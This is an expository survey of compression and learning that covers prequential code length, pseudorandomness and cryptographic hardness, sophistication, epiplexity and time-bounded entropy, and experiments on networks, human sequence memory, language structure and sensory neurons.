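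Yang and colleagues emphasise that the regret needs no held-out data. Every example does end up in the training set, but each block is held out until the network has encoded it. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the last of about 40 blocks contained roughly 12% of the images, and the network that encoded it had trained on the other 88%. The loss on that block minus the final training loss would be a reasonable estimate of the generalisation gap. Comparing the regret with this simpler estimate would show whether the rest of the learning curve, which is what makes the regret a description length, helps to predict generalisation.

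## Compressible sequences that limited learners cannot learn

The code length of a trained network shows how well that network compressed the data, but the same data may have a much shorter description that no practical training would find. The clearest case is the output of a pseudorandom generator. A short program can print it, but no efficient learner can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance.

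### A short program that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The program and seed together describe the output in perhaps 10,000 bits, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 1% of its length.

As with the encrypted text, the obstacle is computing time. If different seeds give unrelated outputs, the chance that any wrong seed fits the first 150 bits is about one in four million, so those bits almost certainly determine the rest. But a computer testing a trillion seeds per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

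Cryptographers define these generators by the tests they pass. Let G stretch k bits into n bits, and let D be any algorithm that reads an n-bit string, runs in time polynomial in k, and answers 0 or 1. G is pseudorandom if, for every such D,

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| ≤ ε(k),

where s is a random seed, u is a string of fair coin flips, and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k.

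Predicting the next bit is one such test. If a learner could predict the thousandth bit correctly 60% of the time, D could run the learner on the first 999 bits and answer 1 whenever the prediction was right. D would then answer 1 for 60% of the generator's outputs and 50% of coin-flip strings, a difference of 0.1. Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982, showing that if no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit, the generator passes every efficient test.

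Such generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on more than a negligible share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (October 2026) calls their existence a widely believed assumption.

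*The program is still there* (2026) shows that, under this assumption, some sources of N-bit strings produce only strings that have a fast program of about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding one of N/2 bits or fewer. A million-bit string from such a source would have a program of around 1,000 bits, but an efficient search would almost certainly not find one of 500,000 bits or fewer. If P = NP, by contrast, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the shortest fast program bit by bit.

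Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm for computing the length of a string's shortest fast program fails on a non-negligible share of random strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates this result.

### Cryptographic hardness of learning

The same assumption limits learning from labelled examples. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to give every input a label. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell these labels from coin flips, even if it chooses which inputs to see labelled.

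A 128-bit key gives 2^128 possible rules. By the Occam bound, a rule from this class that fits 10,000 examples has an error of at most 0.9%, with 95% confidence. But no efficient learner can predict new labels noticeably better than chance, because such a learner could be used to tell the function from coin flips. Theorists call this cryptographic hardness of learning. The examples contain enough information to identify the rule, but the learner doesn't have enough time to find it. The theorem of Blumer and colleagues does not help, because it requires a fast method for finding a short rule.

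Mutual information does not measure this difficulty either. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) compares a random n-bit string X with f(X), where f is a one-way permutation, a one-way function that gives every n-bit input a different n-bit output. Both strings contain n bits of information about X. A forecaster who sees X can easily tell whether any selection of its bits contains an odd number of 1s. A theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin shows that an efficient forecaster who sees only f(X) has at most a negligible advantage over guessing when the selection is random. If these answers were the target of an information bottleneck, the two inputs would still count as equally informative.

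### Sophistication

Before theorists took computing time into account, they had a way to separate the structure in a string from its noise. Kolmogorov presented the idea in a talk in Tallinn in 1974, according to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), and Moshe Koppel later developed it under the name "sophistication". In a simple version, a model of a string x is a set S that contains x. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which

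K(x|S) > log|S| − c.

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, and K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. Under this condition, x is a typical member of S, because no description of x given S saves c bits or more compared with stating its position in the set.

For a record of 10,000 coin flips, S can be the set of all strings of that length, which takes few bits to describe. The record has high complexity but low sophistication. A string that repeats 0001 also has low sophistication, because a short program describes the set that contains only that string.

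Sophistication has several flaws. It depends on the choice of c, and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that it may be unstable. A variant called coarse sophistication adds c to the quantity being minimised instead of fixing it in advance. No algorithm can compute sophistication, and *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that even approximating it requires two linked searches, one for the best set and one for the shortest way to pick out x within that set.

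It is also impossible to prove that any particular string has high sophistication. Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal system cannot prove that a specific string's complexity is above a certain constant, and nearly the same limit applies to sophistication. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that this constant is often no more than a few thousand bits, far less than the information stored in a large AI model.

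Sophistication allows unlimited computing time, which is its most important flaw here. For the million-bit pseudorandom string, S can be the set of all 2^128 possible outputs. A short program describes this set, and stating the string's position in it takes 128 bits. By this measure, the string has little structure and only 128 bits of noise, although all million bits look random to a limited observer.

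Adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication does not repair it. Koppel's version describes a string with a program and an input, and requires the program to halt on every input. This excludes a universal interpreter, which could run any description and so would be a trivial model of every string. But an interpreter with a timer, which prints 0 if the description has not finished in time, always halts. Under a time limit it can serve as the model for every string, so no string's sophistication exceeds the length of this interpreter.

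### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues instead limit the running time of the model in a two-part code. Let X be a random dataset. Among all programs P that can both calculate the probability of any dataset and generate samples within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

They then define

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

S_T, the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), measures the structure in the data, and H_T, the time-bounded entropy, measures what remains unpredictable. Minimum description length compares models for a given dataset, whereas epiplexity is meant to compare datasets for a given amount of computation.

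For the output of a pseudorandom generator with a random seed, Finzi and colleagues prove that, under any polynomial time limit,

n − 2 − n·ε(k) < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + n·ε(k),

where c is a constant. A limited observer therefore sees almost pure noise. The upper limits hold because a program that gives every string the same probability has constant length and uses n bits for the data.

The proof of the lower limit uses the model as a test. Like any code fixed in advance, P can save t or more bits on at most a fraction 2^(−t) of all strings. Checking whether P saves that much on a given string takes polynomial time, so such strings make up at most 2^(−t) + ε(k) of the generator's outputs. Summing over all t limits the average saving on those outputs to 1 + n·ε(k) bits, so a longer program can't save enough bits to offset its length.

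The theorem requires the seed to be random. If X is one fixed output, a program can include the seed that generated it. The time-bounded entropy is then close to zero, and the epiplexity is at most about 128 bits plus the length of the generator. The definition limits the model's running time but not the time needed to find the model.

This also affects the proof that data with high epiplexity exist. Finzi and colleagues consider a random input followed by its output under a pseudorandom function with a fixed key. There are too few short programs to model the outputs for every key, so for some keys the best program must be longer. Assuming one-way functions exist, they prove that the epiplexity of n-bit data can grow at least in proportion to log n. The values in their proof guarantee an epiplexity of only about 18 bits for a million-bit string.

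The growth is only logarithmic because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, while the assumption guarantees only that ε(k) is smaller than any inverse polynomial. If ε(k) shrank exponentially with the length of the key, the same argument would give epiplexity proportional to that length. In either case, no efficient learner could extract the key from data, so the example does not show that a limited learner can acquire much structure.

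### When the order matters

Under Shannon's definition, the order of two variables does not affect their total entropy:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy violates this rule when X is a random n-bit string, Y = f(X), and f is a one-way permutation. Encoding X first takes about n bits, and Y then takes almost none, because a short program can compute f. Encoding Y first also takes about n bits, but X remains hard to predict from Y. If an efficient model gave the correct X probability p on average, drawing one sample from it would invert f with probability p. So p must be negligible, and the expected loss on X is at least log(1/p), which exceeds any fixed multiple of log n when n is large enough.

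Because the chain rule still holds for any single probability distribution, the best efficient forecasts in the two directions cannot both come from the same distribution. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* cites a 2024 theorem about a related measure of description length, which allows random choices and counts computing time. According to the theorem, order matters on average for this measure exactly when one-way functions exist.

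### Estimates from trained networks

Searching all programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues train transformers of different sizes on different amounts of data and look for the shortest two-part code within each computing budget. The easier way to estimate the length of the model part is to measure the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is the prequential regret.

They call this estimate heuristic for two reasons. First, it subtracts the code length of the data given the model from the code length of the data and model together. Either code may be longer than necessary, so the difference is not an upper limit on the length of the model. Second, even if both codes were as short as possible, the argument would show only that a program of the estimated length exists, not that it runs within the time limit, because the argument uses the rule that order does not matter.

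Requential coding avoids both problems by giving an explicit code for the model with a known running time. Qiu and colleagues calculate that evaluating the code's length takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The prequential estimates were usually several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same order.

One set of experiments used elementary cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Networks with 1 to 9 layers took a row of 64 cells as input and predicted the row 48 steps later. The code covered 100 million predicted cells.

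| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Close to the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, 48 steps merely shift the row 48 places to the right, and the networks soon learned this. Their loss fell slowly under rule 54 and not at all under rule 30.

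These estimates do not match the formal definition. A short program can apply any of the three rules 48 times. For 100 million cells, this takes about five billion cell updates, far less computation than running even the smallest network on the same data. So by the definition, all three rules have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy at these budgets. The estimates show what transformers learn when they have to predict the final row directly.

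In another experiment that supports this reading, some networks predicted rule 54 over 64 steps by writing out the row after every fourth step. Above a certain computing budget, they suddenly gave a shorter total code than networks that predicted only the final row, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to simulate the rule. With more computing, data can therefore turn out to have less structure than they seemed to.

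### Chess games and hidden bits

To test the effect of order, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to reverse. The networks reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the result from the starting row, but could not when predicting the starting row from the result.

They then trained networks with 1 million to 160 million weights on 5 billion characters of chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final board, and the other listed the board first. The final board follows from the moves by simple rules, but inferring the moves from the board is harder. The board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity when the computing budget was large enough, but the two versions did not differ at small budgets.

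The researchers next fine-tuned a 10-million-weight network of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The networks were about equally good at solving difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was significantly more accurate at judging, on a nine-category scale, which side was ahead.

Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a better understanding of the board, but the data format could also explain it. The examples in the judging task began with a board, as the board-first games did, while the puzzles were sequences of moves. A fairer comparison would give both networks the same practice at reading boards.

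A third group of experiments shows that predicting data can require more than generating them. A program drew 32 random bits and applied rule 30 four times. The network received the starting row with up to five bits hidden and had to predict the result. With h bits hidden, the loss settled at h bits in total, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This would be expected if the network tried all 2^h possible values of the hidden bits and ruled out those that did not fit the output so far. Epiplexity rose with h, even though the program that generated the data did no inference.

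An easier version used random Markov chains with eight symbols. The network received some of the probabilities that governed the next symbol and had to estimate the rest from a sequence of 512 symbols. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the probabilities were missing, because the network then had to learn both to use the given probabilities and to estimate the missing ones.

### Text and images

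Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the unpredictable details of individual pixels. The researchers suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks.

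For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with model size and data. If the part of the loss due to limited data is (D₀/D)^β after D training tokens, the prequential estimate for a dataset of M tokens approaches

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · M^(1−β) nats

as computing power increases. With their values for D₀ and β, a trillion tokens of text have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, compared with 5 billion for a trillion pixels from images of 32 by 32 pixels. The figure for images rises to about 14 billion if each token is a learned code for part of a larger image.

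The comparison therefore depends on what counts as a token and on the learner. If two networks reach the same final loss, the one that learns more slowly has a larger area under its loss curve, and so gives a higher estimate from the same data. Searching for the best network within the budget reduces the dependence on the learner but doesn't remove it.

### Tests of whether epiplexity predicts usefulness

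Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task. They still expect data with more structure to be more useful on average. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called this hypothesis "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers.

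Researchers trained a separate model with 124 million weights on each of five kinds of text. The correlation between estimated epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks was 0.88, but five points are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. They then selected training data by predicted gains in epiplexity. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained on this data averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection.

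Su and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for raising a second model's estimated epiplexity. After training on the generated text, the second model's average score on language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from a generator without this reward raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from the reward.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) makes a larger comparison, of 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Models trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better after further training, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The final loss on the artificial data was almost unrelated to later performance. But epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches for better programs, the final program led to better predictions than an earlier one but had lower epiplexity.

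Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, criticised a formula used as a proxy for epiplexity when training image models. They constructed two representations with the same score, one that allowed perfect classification and one that allowed only guessing.

In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) created two artificial datasets. The first had a highly regular background, but only 10% of its examples contained the pattern needed for a later task. The second had a simpler background, and 95% of its examples contained the pattern. Li's measure of structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but in two of them the second produced better results on the task after the background changed.

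However, Li measured structure by the lowest loss on held-out data, which can be low even when epiplexity is also low, as with a constant sequence. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the estimates of Finzi and colleagues, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a score calculated without reference to a task cannot distinguish the structure required for that task from other structure.

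## Compression accounts tested against human, animal and network learning

Anyone can calculate a code length for the data a learner receives, even if the learner compresses nothing. This makes it easy to confuse the claims that people, animals and neural networks should compress data, that they behave as if they do, and that they actually do.

The normative claim, that learners ought to compress, needs a proof or simulation showing that compression serves some goal under stated assumptions. The Occam bound is an argument of this kind. Experiments on learners cannot settle whether they ought to compress, because learners may not do what is best for them.

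To show that learners behave as if they compress sequences, researchers need a code that predicts errors, response times or choices better than rival explanations do. They have to fix the code before seeing the results, because description lengths in two languages can differ by more than the length of any sequence in a memory experiment. A code chosen afterwards could make almost any set of easy sequences look short.

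The mechanistic claim that learners carry out compression needs evidence about what they store. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes an experiment by Brady and colleagues in which people were better at recalling colours from pairs that often appeared together. They might have stored each frequent pair in a shorter form, or stored every colour separately and used a colour's usual partner to reconstruct it if it had faded. Only shorter storage would free memory for the other colours in the display, so recall of those colours can help distinguish the two explanations.

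### A simplicity principle and a code to test it

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi argued in 2003 that simplicity guides much of perception, learning and reasoning. Infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of observations, and they proposed that the mind prefers the pattern that describes the observations most briefly. They supported this with mathematical arguments that learners should prefer simpler patterns and experiments suggesting that people do.

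The minimum description length principle is hard to test by itself. A Bayesian learner whose prior matches the code lengths would choose the same patterns, and the principle hardly predicts which patterns people will find simple unless the code is specified.

Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, tested a code for sequences built from two items, such as a high and a low tone. Its two basic instructions are to stay on the same item and to change to the other. A formula in this code can repeat any group of instructions, and repetitions can be nested. The description length is a weighted count of the instructions and digits in the shortest formula. By this measure, six As followed by six Bs have a length of 6, while the shorter sequence ABAAAB has a length of 10.

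In the first experiment, 28 adults listened to sequences of 16 tones. They heard each one eight times and then pressed a key whenever a later repetition contained a wrong tone. The researchers combined response times and errors into a single score in milliseconds. Across the ten sequences, this score correlated with description length at 0.98. Four of the sequences, ranging from strict alternation to eight As followed by eight Bs, all had a description length of 6, and people found them about equally easy.

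The main rival explanation is statistical learning. Listeners may learn how often each tone follows the other and notice improbable transitions. Planton and colleagues therefore jointly estimated the effects of description length and surprise at improbable transitions, in experiments with sequences of different lengths.

| Tones in the sequence | Change in score per unit of description length | Change in score per unit of surprise |
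|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 ms (not significant) | −15 ms |
| 8 | +11 ms | −32 ms |
| 12 | +24 ms | −43 ms |
| 16 | +52 ms | +7 ms (not significant) |

For six-tone sequences, statistical learning explains the results without compression, which is plausible because people can hold about six items in memory uncompressed. Description length matters more as sequences get longer. Surprise may still play a part in the longest sequences, since its effect became significant when the analysis left out wrong tones that produced a transition never heard in the original sequence.

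Planton and colleagues also compared their code with six other measures of complexity using AIC, a score for model fit on which lower is better. With surprise included in every model, their code beat the best of the six, change complexity, by 127 points across all sequence lengths. Change complexity measures how much a sequence changes within all its subsequences. But the two measures correlated almost equally well with average performance, at 0.82 for the code and 0.81 for change complexity. When people rated how complex the 12-tone sequences sounded, some of the other measures predicted the ratings better than the code did.

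The researchers had developed the code for sequences of locations on an octagon, not for these data, and reduced it to two locations. However, they revised it after seeing some of the results. People found ABBAABABBAAB harder than its description length of 8 suggested, apparently because the shortest formula splits runs of identical tones. A new rule against splitting runs raised the length of ABBAAB, for example, from 5 to 9, and improved the overall fit. Planton and colleagues tested this rule on the same data that had prompted it, so it still needs a test on new sequences. The 127-point advantage is for the original code, without the new rule.

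The researchers selected the 12-tone and 16-tone sequences themselves, which could also have favoured the code. But they tested every possible pattern of six tones and every pattern of eight with equal numbers of As and Bs, and their measures also gave the best fit for these shorter sequences alone.

If the revised rule is right, people often miss the shortest description, as a compressor with a limited search would. It is less certain whether they store a compressed formula. Listeners also responded more slowly during complex sequences to a third tone that never belonged to the sequence, although they could detect it without remembering any of the sequence's structure. The effect was only a tenth as large as for ordinary errors, but it suggests that complex sequences demand more attention as well as more memory.

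Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, looked for signs of the code in the brain. In the earlier research on octagons, description length had predicted activity in several brain areas. This correlation supports the idea that the brain responds to the structure the code describes, but more activity could also reflect greater effort. A stronger test of storage would check whether a sequence with a short description leaves more room in memory for something else.

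### Languages that are easy to predict

Limits on memory may also affect the languages people have to learn. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, argue that the structure of human languages makes prediction less demanding. They measure this demand by the predictive information within single utterances. Random letters would have none, so Futrell and Hahn compare real languages with artificial ones that express the same meanings.

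Suppose a message reports the results of two fair coin flips, A and B, and states each result twice. In the order AABB, the part already heard shares one bit with the rest after the first symbol, none after the second and one after the third. In the order ABAB, it shares one bit, then two, then one. Keeping related symbols together therefore reduces predictive information.

In one simulation, each message reported the outcomes of three biased coins in three binary digits. Among all possible codes, only those with a separate digit for each coin had the lowest predictive information. When two coins were strongly correlated, the best code expressed them jointly. Futrell and Hahn compare this to the word "cat", which has no separate parts for fur and whiskers because these features usually occur together. The plural ending is separate because number is largely independent of the other features.

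In all 61 languages tested, word lists had lower predictive information than versions with the sounds scrambled within each word in a way that kept the words roughly pronounceable. Noun endings in five languages and adjective–noun pairs in 12 also had lower predictive information than most of their scrambled counterparts, although the effect was weak for Latin nouns.

For phrases such as "the three cute cats", word orders with lower predictive information were more common across languages, with a correlation of −0.69. This result is less secure than the comparison of word lists because an order and its mirror image have the same predictive information, which leaves only 12 distinct cases, and because the main analysis took its word frequencies from German alone. Other sources of word frequencies gave a correlation in the same direction.

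Predictive information is a lower limit on the memory needed for the best possible predictions, although Futrell and Hahn describe it as the smallest memory that allows them. The best predictions can require more memory than this limit, as they do for the two-state chain. The language data therefore show that the limit is unusually low, which makes it likely but not certain that the memory people need is low too.

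The measure existed long before this research, so nobody tailored it to the results. The comparison languages are more debatable. Scrambling destroys many regularities at once, so real languages would probably also score better than scrambled ones on other measures of order. The stricter comparisons keep the actual noun endings and change only which meaning each one expresses.

Languages may also have low predictive information because of how people learn them. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* notes that speakers produce five or six syllables per second, while people can remember only four to seven unrelated items. Listeners therefore have to group sounds into larger chunks before new sounds displace them. If each generation learns best what it can divide into familiar chunks, languages will gradually acquire such chunks. Futrell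 and Hahn accept that learners' limited memory could produce low predictive information, but they leave open whether the cause is learning or everyday conversation.

### Neurons and the information curve

Neurons allow a more direct test of the past–future bottleneck, because an experimenter can control the statistics of their input. *The Representation of Prediction Error in Auditory Cortex* (Rubin, Ulanovsky and colleagues, 2016) applied the bottleneck to recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised cats. The cats heard blocks of 400 tones at two pitches, in random order. Each pitch had a fixed probability within a block, which was 10%, 50% or 90% in the main analysis.

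Only the number of high tones matters for predicting the next tone, as with flips of a coin of unknown bias. With a memory of four tones, and every probability of a high tone equally likely beforehand, this count takes 2.32 bits and provides 0.173 bits of information about the next tone. The best one-bit summary still provides 0.134 bits.

Rubin and colleagues proposed that a neuron fires more when a tone is more surprising, given a compressed summary of the preceding tones. They calculated 10,000 summaries, with memories of 1 to 50 tones and 200 levels of compression. For each neuron and pitch, they chose the summary whose prediction errors best matched the number of spikes. To check whether searching so many summaries would produce a good match by chance, they repeated the search with 20 shuffled tone sequences. In 78 of 117 cases, the real sequence gave a better match than all the shuffled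 ones, compared with about six expected by chance.

For the cases with the strongest fits, the summaries that worked well usually covered at least ten tones, or more than seven seconds, and could be as coarse as two or three bits. More detailed summaries often matched the responses about equally well, and a neuron that depended on the exact count could have produced nearly the same data. The experiment therefore indicates how much of the past affects the neurons, but it doesn't show that they discard the remaining detail.

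Ordinary adaptation is another possible explanation. A neuron whose response to a pitch weakens with repetition and recovers over several seconds will also respond more strongly to rare tones. Rubin and colleagues mention that models in which synapses weaken with use had failed to explain such responses fully, but earlier researchers had tried only a limited range of these models. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* adds that a response to a rare tone mixes prediction error with the ordinary response to a sound, as well as any error signal caused by the absence of the common tone. Responses to a missing sound are better evidence of prediction because no new sound can cause them, but they do not show compression either.

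*Predictive information in a sensory population* (Palmer, Marre and colleagues, 2013) compared cells in the salamander retina with a theoretical limit: the most information about the future that cells could carry for a given amount of information about the past. The experimenters showed the retina a dark bar that moved with some inertia and received random pushes. They knew the statistics of this motion, so they could calculate the limit without fitting it to the cells. They then showed 30 different future paths, each after 100 different pasts, to measure how much the cells' activity revealed about the future.

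How well information about the past predicts the future depends on what it specifies. In one calculation, 0.42 bits about a moving bar's past provided 0.40 bits about its future if they mainly specified position, but only 0.18 bits if they mainly specified velocity. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past, which could provide at most 0.097 bits about the future. The group reached 98% of this maximum, with an uncertainty of 39 percentage points.

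Each of the 53 recorded cells belonged to at least one group close to the limit, but not every group was close. Each cell belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five, so a search for the best group could favour one that looks closer to the limit because of measurement error. Palmer and colleagues point out that the brain need not read random groups of cells. Showing which groups it does read would make the result much stronger.

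In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained the same model of a retina either to reconstruct the current frame of a film or to predict a later one. Both versions had to limit their energy use. The predictive version matched recordings from macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders better, and matched them best when it predicted 56 to 128 milliseconds ahead. About 16% of its units also responded when a regular series of dark flashes stopped, as some real retinal cells do. The reconstruction version showed no substantial response of this kind.

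In information bottleneck terms, both versions compress, but one keeps information about the present and the other about the future. Taylor and colleagues describe this as a contest between compression and prediction. Their results favour the future as the relevant variable, but do not rule out other forms of efficient coding, some of which better reproduce the regular spacing of retinal cells.

### When networks change features

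*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, from March 2026, uses description length to predict which feature of its training data a network will rely on. Suppose one feature takes L₁ bits to learn and leaves a loss of ℓ₁ bits per label. A second feature takes more bits, L₂, but leaves a lower loss, ℓ₂. A learner that minimises the total description length should switch from the first to the second when the number of examples exceeds

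N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

For example, a colour that indicates the right label 75% of the time leaves a loss of 0.81 bits per label. If the shape of a digit gives the label almost perfectly but takes 1,000 more bits to learn, the learner should switch from colour to shape after about 1,230 examples.

The experiments used small networks and images of handwritten digits, so they did not test learning from sequences. The label usually showed whether the digit was at least 5. In one setting, colour was a simpler but less reliable clue to the label than shape, and the networks moved from using colour to using shape as the training set grew.

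In another setting, the digit's shape indicated the wrong label 15% of the time. Colour was useless by itself, but a pattern at the edge of the image showed which of two colour schemes applied. Each scheme had 50 patterns, so a network had to memorise all 100 to use this clue. The networks relied on shape when the training set was of intermediate size and on the patterns when it was larger. More data therefore made them depend on a clue that would fail if the patterns changed.

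Across many settings, the predicted and observed sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. This account specifies when a change should occur, unlike the claim that every network first fits and then compresses. But it predicts an abrupt switch, and the networks changed gradually.

The description lengths, however, come from networks of the same kind. The researchers trained these on data in which only one feature was informative and measured the extra loss while they learned it. A feature is therefore "simple" if such a network can learn it from few examples. A rival account, that networks use a feature once they have enough data to learn it, could predict much the same switches without referring to compression. The stronger evidence is that networks switched from colour to shape earlier when colour was less reliable. The rival account can explain this too, but only if it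 also includes how much each feature reduces the loss. Description lengths from a code that did not depend on the network's own learning curves would make the test more independent.

### Learning within a sequence

Some networks can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) shows that the usual training loss for such networks is a prequential code length. This length includes the losses on the first items of each sequence, so training rewards a network both for learning a good predictor from few examples and for predicting accurately at the end of the sequence.

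Suppose each training sequence comes from tossing a different coin, whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A network that follows Laplace's rule has the lowest expected loss. Its weights stay fixed while it reads a sequence, but its forecasts change with the count of heads. If most of the training coins landed heads 90% of the time, the best network would start with that expectation instead. What counts as simple for the network therefore depends on its training tasks.

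*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* gives a reason why networks should be trained this way, and its experiments show shortcomings in current methods. The equality between training loss and code length is a mathematical identity, so it holds however well a network learns. The identity also cannot be used to distinguish compression from Bayesian inference, since both lead to the same forecasts.

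### A short solution that standard training misses

Standard training does not favour the shortest description for some formal languages. One such language consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network with a counter can add one for each a, subtract one for each b and predict the end when the count reaches zero. This solution is short and works for strings of any length.

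Nur Lan and colleagues reported in 2022 that recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, could learn several such languages exactly when an evolutionary search minimised the code length of the network plus that of the data. In 2024, Lan and two colleagues showed for one simple language that the exact solution is an optimum of description length but not of the usual training objectives, with or without standard penalties on large weights. Matan Abudy, Lan and colleagues found in 2025 that standard training could move a network away from an exact solution it had started from.

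Chance variation in the training data helps to explain why. Suppose there are 1,000 training strings, in which each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7. Some lengths will occur slightly more or less often than expected. A network that fits 16 separate probabilities to this variation can encode the whole training set in about 12 fewer bits. Standard training rewards this saving, but stating the 16 probabilities would take around 50 bits, so the two-part code is shorter with the single probability of 0.7.

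The failure thus follows from ordinary loss minimisation, without any theory of compression. The alternative succeeds partly because the chosen code gives simple weights short codewords, which suits a counter. The researchers also knew the exact solution in advance. But the way a network's weights are encoded does not affect whether it handles longer strings correctly, so the improvement in generalisation is real for these languages.

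The formal-language results do not contradict the image experiments, because the two sets of experiments measure simplicity differently. In the image experiments, a simple feature is one the network learns from few examples, whereas in the formal-language experiments, a simple network is one whose structure and weights take few bits to write down. Standard training seems to favour solutions that a network can learn quickly, even when another solution has a much shorter description.
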